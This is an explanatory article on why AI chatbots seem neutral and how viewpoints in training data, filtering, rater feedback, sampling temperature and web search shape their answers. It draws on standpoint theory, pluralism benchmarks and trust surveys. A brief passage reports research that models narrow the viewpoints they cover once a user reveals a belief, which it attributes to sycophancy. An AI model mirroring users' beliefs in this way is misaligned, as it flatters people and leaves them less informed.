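# Perceived neutrality of AI systems and how viewpoints in training data carry into their outputs

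## How a language model comes to have a viewpoint

Perceived neutrality is the belief, true or not, that an AI system has no viewpoint or can represent every viewpoint. Most of the systems discussed here are language models, which are programs that learn to predict the next piece of text. They form the core of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People ask these chatbots political, medical and moral questions, and scientists use them to read papers, sort data and sometimes answer surveys in place of human volunteers. If the answers carry someone's perspective, it matters whose, especially when readers think the answers are neutral.

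### No viewpoint, or every viewpoint

People may call an AI tool "neutral" because they believe it has no standpoint or because they believe it can answer from any standpoint, and these two beliefs are easy to confuse. A standpoint is a socially situated perspective, meaning that someone's class, gender, training or experience affects which questions they ask and how they read evidence. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) reviewed what scientists hope to get from AI tools. It found that scientists who want a tool to summarise a literature or referee a paper want it to have no standpoint, while those who want it to replace human participants want it to answer from any standpoint they name. When scientists hold either belief falsely, Messeri and Crockett call it the illusion of objectivity.

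The belief that a chatbot has no viewpoint and the belief that it can represent all viewpoints are different mistakes, because different evidence would refute them. One consistent leaning is enough to show that a chatbot has a viewpoint. To show that it cannot represent all viewpoints, a researcher has to compare the views it attributes to various groups with the views those groups hold. A chatbot that declined every political question would express no political opinion, but it would also represent nobody. A chatbot with strong default opinions might still describe the other side fairly on request.

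Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, list refusing to answer and presenting all reasonable views as separate techniques for making a model more neutral, each with its own drawbacks. Refusal frustrates users, and is itself a bias if the model refuses only one side's questions. Presenting all reasonable views requires somebody to decide which views are reasonable.

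### Collecting the text

A language model learns from a body of text called its training corpus. Commercial developers describe theirs only in outline, so the clearest case is Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which published the data and code for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes starting with 252.6 billion web documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and adding academic PDFs, computer code and a little encyclopaedia text. Common Crawl also appears in OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) and in Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic adds text from physical works it acquired.

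Website owners have some say in which pages are collected at this step. They can post a file called robots.txt to ask particular crawlers (the programs that copy web pages) to stay away. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) checked these files at several thousand news sites that an independent rating organisation had graded for accuracy. Among sites with such a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones asked at least one AI crawler to stay away, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites had been 23% in September 2023.

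That measures what sites permit, which can differ from what ends up in a corpus. Compliance with the files is voluntary, although OpenAI and Anthropic both state that their crawlers respect them. Archives may also hold copies made before a site blocked crawlers, and OpenAI has partnerships that can include access to publishers' archives. Still, the restrictions tend to reduce the share of careful journalism in a corpus, by an amount that nobody outside the companies can currently calculate.

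### Filtering it

Raw web text is mostly junk and repetition, so people write rules to filter it. For Olmo 3, rules that removed spam, adult content, very short pages and non-English pages cut the number of web documents by 84.6%. Removing duplicates then eliminated three-quarters of the rest, leaving 9.7 billion documents. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook account of the standard pipeline, says developers also select for safety and ethical constraints, usually by rules of thumb.

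Ettinger and colleagues then scored the surviving pages for quality. They trained a small classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to recognise text resembling a set of good examples. These were largely chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations, so a high-quality page was roughly one that looked like a helpful answer. They used the scores to decide how often the model would see each page. In one illustration, the method drops the bottom 40% of pages on a topic and includes the top 5% seven times.

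Olmo 3's developers chose the balance of topics in its training data by training many tiny models on different mixtures, testing them, and calculating which mixture would give the best average score. The chosen mixture greatly increased the share of science, mathematics and software text. Politics was one of the 24 topics used to sort the text, so the amount of political writing in the training data depended on how much it helped with tests of skills such as coding and arithmetic. In the final corpus, 76.1% of the text came from Common Crawl, 13.6% from academic PDFs, and 0.04% from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks.

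Filtering training data can amount to choosing a viewpoint, even though it doesn't look like it. Developers commonly select text that resembles a reference collection, as *AboutMe* (2024) documents, so the choice of collection affects what the model learns from. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) describes how researchers rebuilt the quality filter from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and ran it on American high-school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to writing from larger schools, urban centres, better-educated areas and places with more expensive houses. Such filters also don't reliably pick out truth or literary merit. *Language Models* (2023), a guide for general readers, sensibly concludes that what counts as better training data is "a subjective question of values and norms".

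### Pretraining: predicting the next word

Pretraining is the first and largest training stage. The model works through the corpus token by token (a token is a word or a fragment of one), and before each token it assigns a probability to everything in its vocabulary. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the tokens which really came next receive more probability. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, write the quantity that training tries to make small as

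$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[\sum_{l} \log Q_\theta(x_l \mid x_{<l})\right]$$

where $P$ is the distribution of text in the data, $Q_\theta$ is the model's prediction and $x_{<l}$ is everything before the current token. Making this small is mathematically the same as bringing $Q_\theta$ as close as possible to $P$. A model that did it perfectly would reproduce the proportions in its corpus.

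Suppose the phrase "this policy is" appears many times in the corpus, followed by "good" in 75% of cases and "bad" in 25%. If the model gives "good" a probability of $q$ and "bad" a probability of $1-q$, its average penalty is $-(0.75 \ln q + 0.25 \ln(1-q))$. The penalty is 0.69 at $q = 0.5$ and 0.65 at $q = 0.9$. It is smallest, at 0.56, when $q = 0.75$. So a well-fitted model learns the 75/25 split, which reflects how often each word follows the phrase, not whether the policy is good or bad.

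The formula counts text, though, not people. Someone who writes a thousand different comments counts a thousand times, someone who never posts isn't counted, and a page that the filtering stage repeated seven times counts seven times. The 75% therefore need not match the share of people who like the policy. Developers can also change the formula. Verine and colleagues showed that three published alternatives all favour typical text over coverage of the full range, which disadvantages the 25%.

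Olmo 3 then trained on another 100 billion tokens of material selected to improve its mathematics, coding and question answering. More than half was synthetic (written or rewritten by a program). Some came from other companies' models, including Google's Gemini, so any leanings in those models could have passed to Olmo 3.

### Post-training: examples and ratings

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but is a poor assistant. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because the web contains lists of questions. Post-training trains it to answer. Olmo 3's post-training followed the usual sequence. The model first imitated example answers. It then trained on pairs of answers, one marked as better, so that answers like the better one became more probable. Finally, it produced its own answers and received rewards for good ones, including answers to mathematics problems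 that a program could check.

During post-training, a viewpoint can enter through the people who write the examples, the people who rank the answers, and the instructions they follow. In its September 2026 documentation for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes post-training toward the values in a written "constitution" and using crowd workers to choose between answers. OpenAI reports that experienced professionals helped create training data for GPT-5.2 and that earlier OpenAI models generated some of it. Fisher and colleagues note that the people who supply such feedback may bias a model, often unintentionally and sometimes on purpose.

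Post-training can also overwrite what pretraining learned. If raters mark down every answer that takes sides, the model with the 75/25 split may learn to reply that people disagree about the policy. It may instead answer "good" well over 75% of the time if raters like the policy. The proportions in a finished chatbot's answers are therefore a poor guide to the proportions in its corpus.

### Sampling: how 75% becomes 100%

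A trained model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a separate procedure picks one. That procedure usually has a setting called temperature, $t$, which controls how often it picks less probable words. The standard rule, given by Verine and colleagues, raises each probability to the power $1/t$, then divides each result by their total so that they again add up to one.

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities don't change. At 0.5, the power is 2, so the rule squares the probabilities: 0.75 becomes 0.5625 and 0.25 becomes 0.0625. Dividing each by their sum, 0.625, gives 0.9 and 0.1. At zero, the procedure always picks the most likely word.

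| Temperature | "good" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63% | 37% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.6 | 86% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 10% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

A majority view in the data can thus become the only view in the output, even if nobody edited the data or instructed the model to favour that view. If a million people ask the question at temperature zero, they all get the answer "good". The table includes a row for 0.6 because Ettinger and colleagues used that temperature when they tested Olmo 3's assistant versions. The example is much simpler than a real answer, which runs to hundreds of tokens, each depending on those before it. That dependence can make the imbalance worse, because once the model has written "good", reasons in favour become the likely continuation.

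Raising the temperature is only a partial remedy, because it can only flatten the distribution the model learned in training. A model's vocabulary contains many thousands of tokens, most of which make no sense in any given place, and a high temperature makes these more likely along with the minority view. Verine and colleagues showed that beyond some point the output covers less of the range of real text. Experiments on opinions give mixed results. In *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (2024), higher temperatures brought the spread of GPT's judgments about abusive and offensive language closer to the spread among human judges, though most items in one of the datasets had only two or three judges. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), Microsoft's small model Phi-3, prompted to answer as members of various social groups, gave answers that varied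 too little even at high temperatures.

### Answers that come from a web search

A slanted answer can come from web pages the model retrieves rather than from its training. Many chatbots can search the web while answering a question, and the model then uses the pages it finds to write its answer. GPT-5.2's training data runs to August 2025, and Anthropic gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff for Claude Fable 5.1. If either model accurately describes an event after its cutoff, the information came from a search or from the user.

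Companies treat training on content separately from fetching it to answer a request. OpenAI's summary distinguishes access to partners' archives from the right to display partners' content in its products. Website owners can also allow or block each use individually, because Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues list separate crawlers for them: GPTBot, which gathers training data for OpenAI, and ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when a user's request requires them. So a lopsided answer about last week's news may reflect which pages the search returned, though training still affects how the model summarizes them.

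### Viewpoint, error and slant

A viewpoint is also different from a factual error, such as giving the wrong year for an election, which a reader can check in a reference book. Fisher and colleagues give an example in which a user asks what share of a budget should go to schools, and the chatbot correctly replies that the current share is 30%. Readers may take the figure as an endorsement. A model that answered every budget question this way would have a viewpoint, because it would treat existing arrangements as the natural starting point, even though every sentence it wrote could be true.

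Slant is a narrower term for a systematic tilt toward one party, group or ideology across many answers. Fisher and colleagues point out that because sampling is partly random, a model that is neutral on average can still sometimes give a biased answer. A slanted model can also give an answer that goes against its slant. In the 75/25 example at temperature 1, a quarter of users would see the chatbot condemn the policy, and a screenshot from one of them would be very little evidence of how the model answers overall.

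The same viewpoint in a chatbot's answers could come from the corpus, the filter, the raters, the temperature or the search results, and telling these apart takes access to the data or an experiment that changes it. The following sections therefore separate evidence that a viewpoint exists from evidence of its origin. Evidence of origin is much scarcer, largely because the corpora are closed. European Union law now requires developers to publish summaries of their training content, and AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from Trinity College Dublin, had found 80 of them by December 2026, with another 46 apparently missing. It graded most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's summaries around C for transparency and D+ for usefulness. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* for 2025 likewise describes training data as still opaque. In OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.2, the entry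 for the most relevant website domains its crawler visited lists categories such as "community and general-interest sites" but names no domains.

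## The argument that no system is free of a standpoint

A viewpoint can enter a chatbot's answers at any stage from data collection to sampling. Messeri and Crockett go further, arguing that every AI tool has a standpoint and that science will suffer if researchers forget it. Their case mixes experiments, philosophy and forecasts, which deserve quite different amounts of confidence.

### Messeri and Crockett's argument

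Messeri and Crockett looked at recent papers on AI's potential for research and found that scientists imagine four roles for it. The Oracle summarises the literature and suggests hypotheses. The Surrogate generates data that would be hard to collect, including answers from simulated human participants. The Quant analyses datasets too large or complex for people, and the Arbiter referees papers and predicts which findings other laboratories could repeat. Each role creates work for the others. Surrogates produce data for Quants to analyse, which leads to more papers for Arbiters to referee and Oracles to summarise.

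Laid out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyone who does research has a standpoint, which influences the questions they ask and the answers they accept.
2. An AI tool carries the standpoints of its training data and its developers.
3. Scientists see AI tools as more objective than people, and trust them for that reason.
4. Trusted tools that save time and money will spread.
5. As they spread, science will favour the questions AI can handle and the standpoints AI can express.
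6. Scientists who think the tools have no standpoint, or have all of them, won't notice the narrowing.

Messeri and Crockett call the result a monoculture, after the farming practice of growing only one crop, which is efficient but vulnerable to pests. In a "monoculture of knowing", one set of methods crowds out the rest. Something similar happened when social scientists moved their studies online, and questionnaires, which are easy to put on a web page, became more common than observations of behaviour. In a "monoculture of knowers", one standpoint replaces many, and scientists under the illusion of objectivity don't look for the missing ones.

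The claim about trust has the best evidence. Messeri and Crockett cite experiments in which people trusted AI more when a task seemed objective, when it called for deliberation rather than intuition, when human bias was unwelcome and when the workload was heavy. Scientific research fits these conditions well. Other work they cite found that people treat apparent objectivity as a sign of credibility. But these findings are about people in general, and applying them to scientists, who might know better, is an inference.

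They also cite studies suggesting that standpoints matter in science. Researchers' choice of topics correlates with their race and gender, and papers by ethnically and gender-diverse teams are cited more often. These findings are correlations, and citations measure attention as well as quality.

The monocultures are a prediction. In 2024 Messeri and Crockett pointed to growing numbers of papers that mention AI, and to the extra citations that papers using it receive, but they described the dangers as ones that "may arise if these trends continue". They also cite no measurement of how many scientists hold the illusion of objectivity. The closest experiments found a different mistake, which is that people who look up explanations online, or answer test questions with AI help, overestimate how much they themselves understand. Researchers have since begun testing whether AI narrows the range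 of topics that scientists study.

No experiment could establish that every researcher has a standpoint or that every tool inherits some standpoint. For these claims, Messeri and Crockett rely on an older debate about objectivity.

### Nagel, Haraway and Harding

Messeri and Crockett call the imagined neutral knower's position a "view from nowhere". The philosopher Thomas Nagel made the phrase famous, though he never thought anyone could occupy that position. In an earlier lecture, printed in *The Tanner Lectures on Human Values*, he described the world as physics presents it, with no centre, no points of view, and nothing about how things look or feel to any particular creature. In *The View from Nowhere*, Nagel (1986) argued that this kind of detachment must coexist with the inside perspectives it leaves out, and that the two can't always be reconciled. The philosopher Bernard Williams,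 in *A Passion for the Beyond*, his review for the London Review of Books, explained that objectivity for Nagel is a style of understanding that describes a point of view from outside it, and that Nagel thought this understanding would always be incomplete.

Physics can leave out what people care about, but a question such as whether to raise taxes is mostly about what people care about. An answer to it with every point of view removed would contain very little.

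Haraway (1988), in *Situated Knowledges*, was much more hostile to the idea, calling the claim to see "everything from nowhere" a "god trick". One of her examples is the colour photograph of a distant planet. Magazines present it as a record of what is there, but engineers have reassembled it from digital signals and enhanced the colours. Such pictures can still be accurate. She objects to observers who hide their standpoint, because nobody can then hold them to account.

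Haraway also rejected relativism, the position that all views are equally good because every view comes from somewhere. She described it as "a way of being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally" and called it a second god trick. Her two tricks, described 36 years earlier, match almost exactly the two forms of the illusion of objectivity, in which a tool seems to have either no standpoint or every standpoint. She also distrusted wholes made by adding up partial views, which is more or less what a chatbot produces when it lists what various people think.

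Harding turned this into advice about method. She worked within feminist standpoint theory, a family of views that start inquiry from women's lived experience, especially of caring work (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Feminist Standpoint Theory*). In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (1993), she argued that ordinary scientific method is too weak because researchers who check each other's work can remove the values they disagree on, since somebody will object, but not a value they all share.

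Her main example comes from the sociologist Dorothy Smith. Male scholars whose wives looked after the house and children tended to see that work as natural, so they didn't study it as labour. Handling the data more carefully would not have corrected this, because the omission came earlier, in the choice of what to study. Starting from the lives of the women who do this work raises the missing questions of why they do it and what the economy gains from it.

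Harding called the usual standard of objectivity "weak objectivity". Her alternative, strong objectivity, requires researchers to examine their own community as critically as they examine their subject, and to begin from the lives of people whom that community has left out. Anyone can do this, including men, though she was clear that it guarantees nothing. Her most disputable claim is that values that advance democracy have systematically led to less distorted beliefs. This is a claim about the history of science, so it needs evidence case by case.

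Her central point applies to AI. Comparing several chatbots will show where their leanings differ, but it won't reveal any leanings they share because they learned from similar web pages.

The word "standpoint" means something slightly different for software than for people. For Messeri and Crockett, a person's standpoint can be an advantage, since their experience may help them understand things that others miss. A language model can reproduce the slant of a nurse's writing without having had the nurse's experience. In 1988, Haraway warned against claiming to see from the position of less powerful people while only borrowing their vision, and her warning applies rather well to the Surrogate.

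### Five meanings of "neutral"

Fisher and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about politics through different arguments. They argue that a moderate position is still a position, and that silence favours whichever side is already stronger. Even the wish to be neutral rests on particular values, such as tolerance. These arguments are persuasive about neutrality in general, but a developer has to build a specific system, and "neutral" has several meanings that call for different answers.

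Suppose a country is debating whether to lower the voting age from 18 to 16, and 70% of people oppose the change, all because they think 16-year-olds are too immature. The other 30% support it for three reasons: 15% say that 16-year-olds can work and pay tax, 10% that voting early builds a habit, and 5% that young people will live longest with the results. A user asks a chatbot whether the country should make the change.

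| Meaning of "neutral" | What the chatbot does | Share of the argument that is against the change |
|---|---|---|
| Taking no side | Declines, or gives only facts such as the current voting age | No argument at all |
| Treating sides alike | Makes the case for each side at equal length | 50% |
| Reflecting opinion in proportion | Argues against the change in 70 of every 100 conversations | 70%, across many conversations |
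| Covering every reasonable view | Gives each of the four reasons a paragraph | 25% |
| Winning equal approval | Uses whatever wording both camps approve of equally and as much as possible | Depends on the readers |

Depending on how neutrality is defined, the same majority view receives anywhere from none of the argument to 70% of it, and each definition is defensible. Some of these definitions can be combined. A long answer could include all four reasons and still spend 70% of its words on the case against, but it would not treat the sides equally or stay silent.

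The names for several of these ideas come from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which calls a model distributionally pluralistic if it is as likely to give each answer as a chosen population is. Such a model is neutral over many conversations, but each user may still get a one-sided answer, and 30 of those 100 users would hear only the case for change. Someone must also choose the population, and that choice can determine the result. If the 70% comes from a poll of adults, it leaves out the 16-year-olds the policy is about, and Harding would have started with them.

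Their term for covering every reasonable view is Overton pluralism, after the "Overton window", the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable at a given time. They define a reasonable answer as one supported by suggestive but inconclusive evidence, or one that significant parts of the population would agree with. By that definition, the habit argument, at 10%, probably counts as reasonable, while the 5% argument may or may not.

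A third kind, steerable pluralism, means that a model can faithfully answer from a perspective the user names, which is what a Surrogate needs.

Training can exchange one kind of neutrality for another. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* reports that post-training moves models away from expressing views in proportion and toward covering a range of them. A base model gives varied answers when asked the same question repeatedly, while the finished assistant tends to give one longer answer that contains several of them. A researcher who measured only the variety between answers would therefore conclude that diversity had collapsed, even though it might seem to have improved within a single answer.

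Fisher and colleagues describe two ways a chatbot can approximate neutrality. In "uniform neutrality" it answers every user in the same way, and in "reflective neutrality" it mirrors each user's own leaning, though they note that mirroring may reinforce people's biases. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* treats a similar behaviour as a failure. It reports that models cover fewer viewpoints once a user reveals a belief, and attributes this to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear.

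The claim that political neutrality is impossible is true if it means neutrality in every sense at once, but too strong if it means neutrality in any one sense. For example, a chatbot can easily give two sides equal space, and anyone can check whether it did. But choosing that test over the others requires a value judgement. Fisher and colleagues more or less accept this, since they follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree.

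### Measuring coverage: the OvertonScore

Coverage has the most developed measure. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, defined a model's OvertonScore as the average share of viewpoints that its answers represent:

$$\text{OvertonScore}(M) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|C(M, x_i)|}{|W(x_i)|}$$

Here $W(x_i)$ is the set of viewpoints on question $x_i$, and $C(M, x_i)$ is the set that model $M$'s answer covers. In the voting-age example, an answer with only the majority's reason covers one of the four viewpoints and scores 0.25. Adding the tax argument raises the score to 0.5. Weighting each viewpoint by the share of people who hold it changes the two scores to 0.7 and 0.85.

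To find out which viewpoints exist, the researchers recruited 1,208 people in the United States, matched to the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person answered three of 60 questions. For each, they wrote their own view, voted on other participants' statements, and rated eight models' answers from 1 to 5 for how well each answer represented their perspective. A program then grouped people who had voted alike. A viewpoint counted as covered if its group rated the answer at least 4 on average.

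The eight models, all from 2024 or 2025, had an average score of 0.39, so a typical answer left out about six viewpoints in ten. On gun control, seven of the eight models covered none of the six viewpoints that the program found. Pooling the best answers from all eight models raised the score only to 0.69. This is roughly what Harding's argument would predict, since comparing and combining models doesn't recover what they all leave out.

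The weighted and unweighted versions of the score can give very different results. On the death penalty, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 covered four of nine viewpoints, but only 6.6% of participants held those four. On gay conversion therapy, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered two of 13, but 82% of participants held them. DeepSeek R1's answer scores much higher on the unweighted version and Claude's much higher on the weighted one, so which answer counts as more neutral depends on the version used.

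One reason to be wary of the unweighted figures is that only about 60 people answered each question, so some "viewpoints" were held by very few people. On universal basic income, the only viewpoint DeepSeek V3 covered belonged to 1.7% of participants, or one person. The groups do reflect real disagreement on the whole, since people approved of 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from other groups. But the program counted every group it found as part of the Overton window, without checking whether the group's view was reasonable. Poole-Dayan and colleagues call such scores "situated measures, not universal truths".

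A high coverage score also doesn't guarantee a good answer. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes pairing coverage with validity, the share of the views in an answer that people support or consider defensible. A chatbot that gave all four reasons on the voting age and invented four more would have perfect coverage but a validity of 0.5.

Covering more viewpoints is also different from looking neutral. For seven of the models, Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared coverage on 15 political questions with the results of an earlier study in which people judged answers for partisan slant. Models that covered more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41. With only seven models, a correlation of that size could easily be chance, so it does not establish a trade-off. Still, OpenAI's o4-mini had the best coverage on those questions and ranked second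 most slanted among all the models in the earlier study.

### Objections

Some questions have correct answers that don't depend on anyone's class or gender, such as when the polls close or what two numbers add up to. Sorensen and colleagues separate correct answers from merely reasonable ones, and warn that a model without a sensible boundary between acceptable and unacceptable views may create false balance. Models do make this mistake. Fisher and colleagues asked several models about rights drawn from the United Nations' declaration of human rights, where they thought a plain answer was right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet offered a range of viewpoints 68.8% of the time.

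Standpoint theorists can accept most of this objection. Haraway wanted "faithful accounts of a 'real' world", and Harding's main complaint was about which questions researchers ask. The boundary between correct and reasonable answers is also less clear than it seems. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as correct if it can be conclusively verified, or if an overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it, and such a majority can be mistaken. But the objection limits the argument. If having a standpoint means that a tool's makers decided which functions to include, a pocket calculator has one too, and that is no cause for concern. The claim that every tool has a standpoint is interesting only where the standpoint changes an answer that matters, and the claim alone isn't enough to identify those cases.

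A different objection is that a model's standpoint is much easier to measure than a person's. A researcher can put the same question to a chatbot a thousand times, then change one word and try again. A person would not tolerate this and would also remember the previous question. If the danger is an observer whom nobody can hold to account, a well-tested model might be preferable to an untested human expert.

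This seems right but incomplete. Fisher and colleagues make a similar proposal, a "political nutrition label" listing a model's leanings and their likely sources. But a measurement needs a definition of neutrality and a group of people to compare with, and both bring in a standpoint. The OvertonScore's participants all lived in the United States, so it can't detect a view that is common in Kenya but absent from American debate. Measurement can correct the belief that a model has no standpoint, but it doesn't remove the standpoint, and knowing about a bias doesn't cancel its effect. Fisher and colleagues cite research in which biased models influenced people's political decisions even when those people knew about the bias.

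The strongest objection to the forecast is that human science has monocultures too, as Messeri and Crockett acknowledge. They write that for most of its history, science was done by a demographically uniform group who mistook their shared outlook for an unbiased one. Scholars from minority groups still tend to produce more innovative work, but their colleagues tend to take up less of it. The fair comparison for an AI referee is therefore with the referees journals actually have, and Messeri and Crockett don't measure whether AI would be worse.

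They reply that any new tool can create a monoculture, but AI is unusual because it could enter so many fields at once and is reputed to be a superhuman collaborator. In an interview in Scientific American's *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*, Crockett added that when many fields build on one underlying model, an error in it can spread through all of them.

Simple arithmetic supports the worry about scale. If a hundred referees have unrelated biases of similar size, their average judgement will typically be off by about a tenth as much as a single referee's. A hundred copies of one model share the same bias, so averaging their judgements doesn't reduce it. Human referees fall in between, because they went to similar universities and read the same journals. How much diversity science would lose by switching to AI depends on how diverse its referees are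 now and how many different models would replace them.

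## Why people take AI answers to be neutral, and what follows when they do

Messeri and Crockett's forecast depends on the claim that people trust AI tools because they think machines are more objective than humans. Research on the general public supports a weaker version of this claim. Some people do believe machines are more objective, but more readily in some comparisons than in others, and regular chatbot users trust chatbots far more than everyone else does.

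### The machine heuristic

In *Machine Heuristic*, Sundar and Kim (2019) gave that name to the mental shortcut of assuming that machines are more secure and trustworthy than humans. In their experiment, 160 people made airline reservations with either a machine or a human agent, and those with the machine were more willing to reveal their credit card information. Sundar told Penn State that the type of agent made no difference to people who didn't hold this belief.

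That experiment was about privacy. Other researchers use the same idea to explain why machines seem objective: people reason that a machine has no emotions or personal interests and follows fixed rules, so its answer must be unbiased. This reasoning works for a pocket calculator, but for a language model it leaves out the people who filtered the text, wrote the example answers and rated the results. Sundar made a similar point about the booking agent, which had no intention of misusing anyone's credit card, although the people running it might.

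People can also hold a negative machine heuristic, the belief that machines are too rigid for judgements that need nuance. Which of the two a person applies depends partly on what they think of other people. In research on content moderation, users who distrusted other humans tended to be more positive about machines.

### A chatbot and a professor on sunscreen

Two German experiments, published in 2026, tested whether perceived objectivity explains trust in a chatbot's health advice. The researchers preregistered both, recording their hypotheses before they had the results.

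In the first, 508 adults imagined that a friend wanted advice about buying sunscreen with nanoparticles. They read a conversation in which a chatbot called ChatAI correctly explained the subject. Half of them had first seen a disclaimer about the chatbot's unknown data sources and possible quality problems. Everyone then rated the chatbot on seven-point scales.

The disclaimer had no statistically significant effect on trust in the chatbot or on the credibility of the information, and its effect on perceived objectivity was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance to count. Excluding the 55% of participants who failed a check on whether they remembered the disclaimer didn't change the result.

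Perceived objectivity, by contrast, was closely related to trust, with variation in one accounting for about 70% of the variation in the other. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because both ratings came from the same questionnaire and someone who likes chatbots will probably give high marks on each. Attitudes towards chatbots were strongly related to every rating.

In the second experiment, with 1,059 people, some participants read the information as an answer from the chatbot, ChatAI, and others as an answer from a scientist, "Prof. Dr. J. Schmidt". The researchers expected the machine heuristic to favour the chatbot, but participants rated the scientist as more trustworthy (5.64 against 5.11), more credible by a similar margin, and more objective. The difference in perceived objectivity statistically accounted for most of the gap in trust and nearly all of the gap in credibility,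 so people did seem to trust whichever source looked more objective.

A professor is a demanding comparison, and the chatbot still scored well above the scale's midpoint of 4. Another surprise was that participants rated the information as more objective when it appeared gradually, like a live chat, than when it appeared all at once, regardless of the source. Chatbots normally answer this way, so some of their apparent objectivity may come from the format rather than from beliefs about machines.

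### Compared with whom?

How neutral AI seems also depends on which humans people have in mind. The University of Exeter press release *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* describes a YouGov survey of 11,000 people in eight European countries. Respondents estimated how likely they were to face discrimination in public-sector hiring if AI made the decisions and if human recruiters did. A randomly chosen half rated the AI first, and the rest rated the humans first.

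People who had just thought about human recruiters judged AI more favourably, while people who had just thought about AI became more critical of recruiters. The university's announcement gives no effect sizes, so the shifts could be small. But the order of two questions made AI look fairer even though participants had learned nothing about how a real hiring system performs. Florian Stoeckel, one of the researchers, warned that anyone who wants the public to accept an AI system could dwell on human failings without ever showing that the system is fair.

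This fits with the sunscreen result better than it first appears to, because people associate prejudice with recruiters but mostly don't think of it when a professor is explaining nanoparticles.

Such beliefs can change what people do. In field experiments on recruitment in the technology sector, using AI narrowed the gap between men and women in completing job applications. Survey answers suggested that women had expected more bias from human evaluators, and they may well have been right. The machine heuristic can lead people to a correct conclusion about a particular system, but it is a poor test for bias because it would lead them to the same conclusion about a biased system.

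### What regular users believe

Surveys and rating scales show little about how people reason about neutrality. *Action, Ease & Personalization* (Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), draws on interviews with 27 people in the United States and 26 in India. All used chatbots at least weekly and followed the news at least somewhat closely. They shared their screens and talked through what they were doing.

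Some interviewees worried about bias, including one who called chatbots a "black box" and suspected that they might covertly promote products. Others thought chatbots were less biased than their other sources, for reasons that match the two forms of perceived neutrality. One American said that chatbots "don't have an opinion", which is the belief that they have no viewpoint. Many of the Indians and several of the Americans considered chatbots neutral because they combine many sources, which is close to the belief that they represent every viewpoint. One Indian interviewee used Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web, to avoid the one-sided opinions of officials and news channels.

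An answer that combines many sources can still lean heavily on one of them, but only one of the 53 interviewees, an American, raised this. This person wanted to know what percentage of an answer came from each source, and worried about an answer that was "70% Fox News".

Links made answers more convincing even though people seldom opened them. One American reasoned that there was no need to check an answer because you always could. In a news agency story carried by Lokmat Times, Ziang Xiao of Johns Hopkins University said the format was also to blame, because people read a summary paragraph and assume it is unbiased and factual.

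The interviewees usually checked an answer when the stakes were high or when it contradicted what they already believed. People who check for the second reason catch slant against their views but miss slant in their favour. The interviewees seemed to check most often by asking a second chatbot. Harding's argument implies that this method misses leanings the two chatbots share.

Interviews like these show which beliefs exist, but not how common they are, so Barchas-Lichtenstein and colleagues avoid percentages. CNTI's *About This Study* acknowledges that the team's high regard for journalism may have influenced the interviews. That may help explain why the report is rather harsh on Indians who turned to chatbots to escape bias in the mainstream media. Its criticism is fair, though, in that chatbots learn from the same media and search it for answers.

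### Why polls look different

Polls show much less trust. The Center Square's *Poll: Most Americans don't trust AI for news* (2026) reports that 57% of American voters had little or no trust in AI to provide accurate and unbiased information about politics and current events. Of the 2,585 people surveyed, 29% trusted it "not very much" and 28% "not at all".

The most obvious reason for the difference is that CNTI recruited weekly users, whereas about half of American adults never use a chatbot (Pew Research Center, 2026). Even fewer use chatbots for news. In a Pew Research Center survey in August 2025, 75% of Americans said they never did.

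The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), based on an international survey, found that 44% of users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users and 20% of people overall. The overall figure would be consistent with users being the 10% of people who get news from chatbots each week, since 10% of 44 plus 90% of 17 is 19.7. Polls of the whole public therefore mostly reflect the views of people who don't get news from chatbots.

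Higher trust among chatbot users doesn't show that using a chatbot makes people trust it, because people who trust chatbots are more likely to start using them, and people who had a bad experience may have stopped. Even among users, only a minority (44%) trust them.

The 57% can't be read as the share of voters who think AI is biased, because "accurate and unbiased" combines two properties. A voter who thinks that chatbots have no politics but make things up should answer that they don't trust them. Accuracy alone gives people reason to worry. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of American adults, only 20% considered it easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate.

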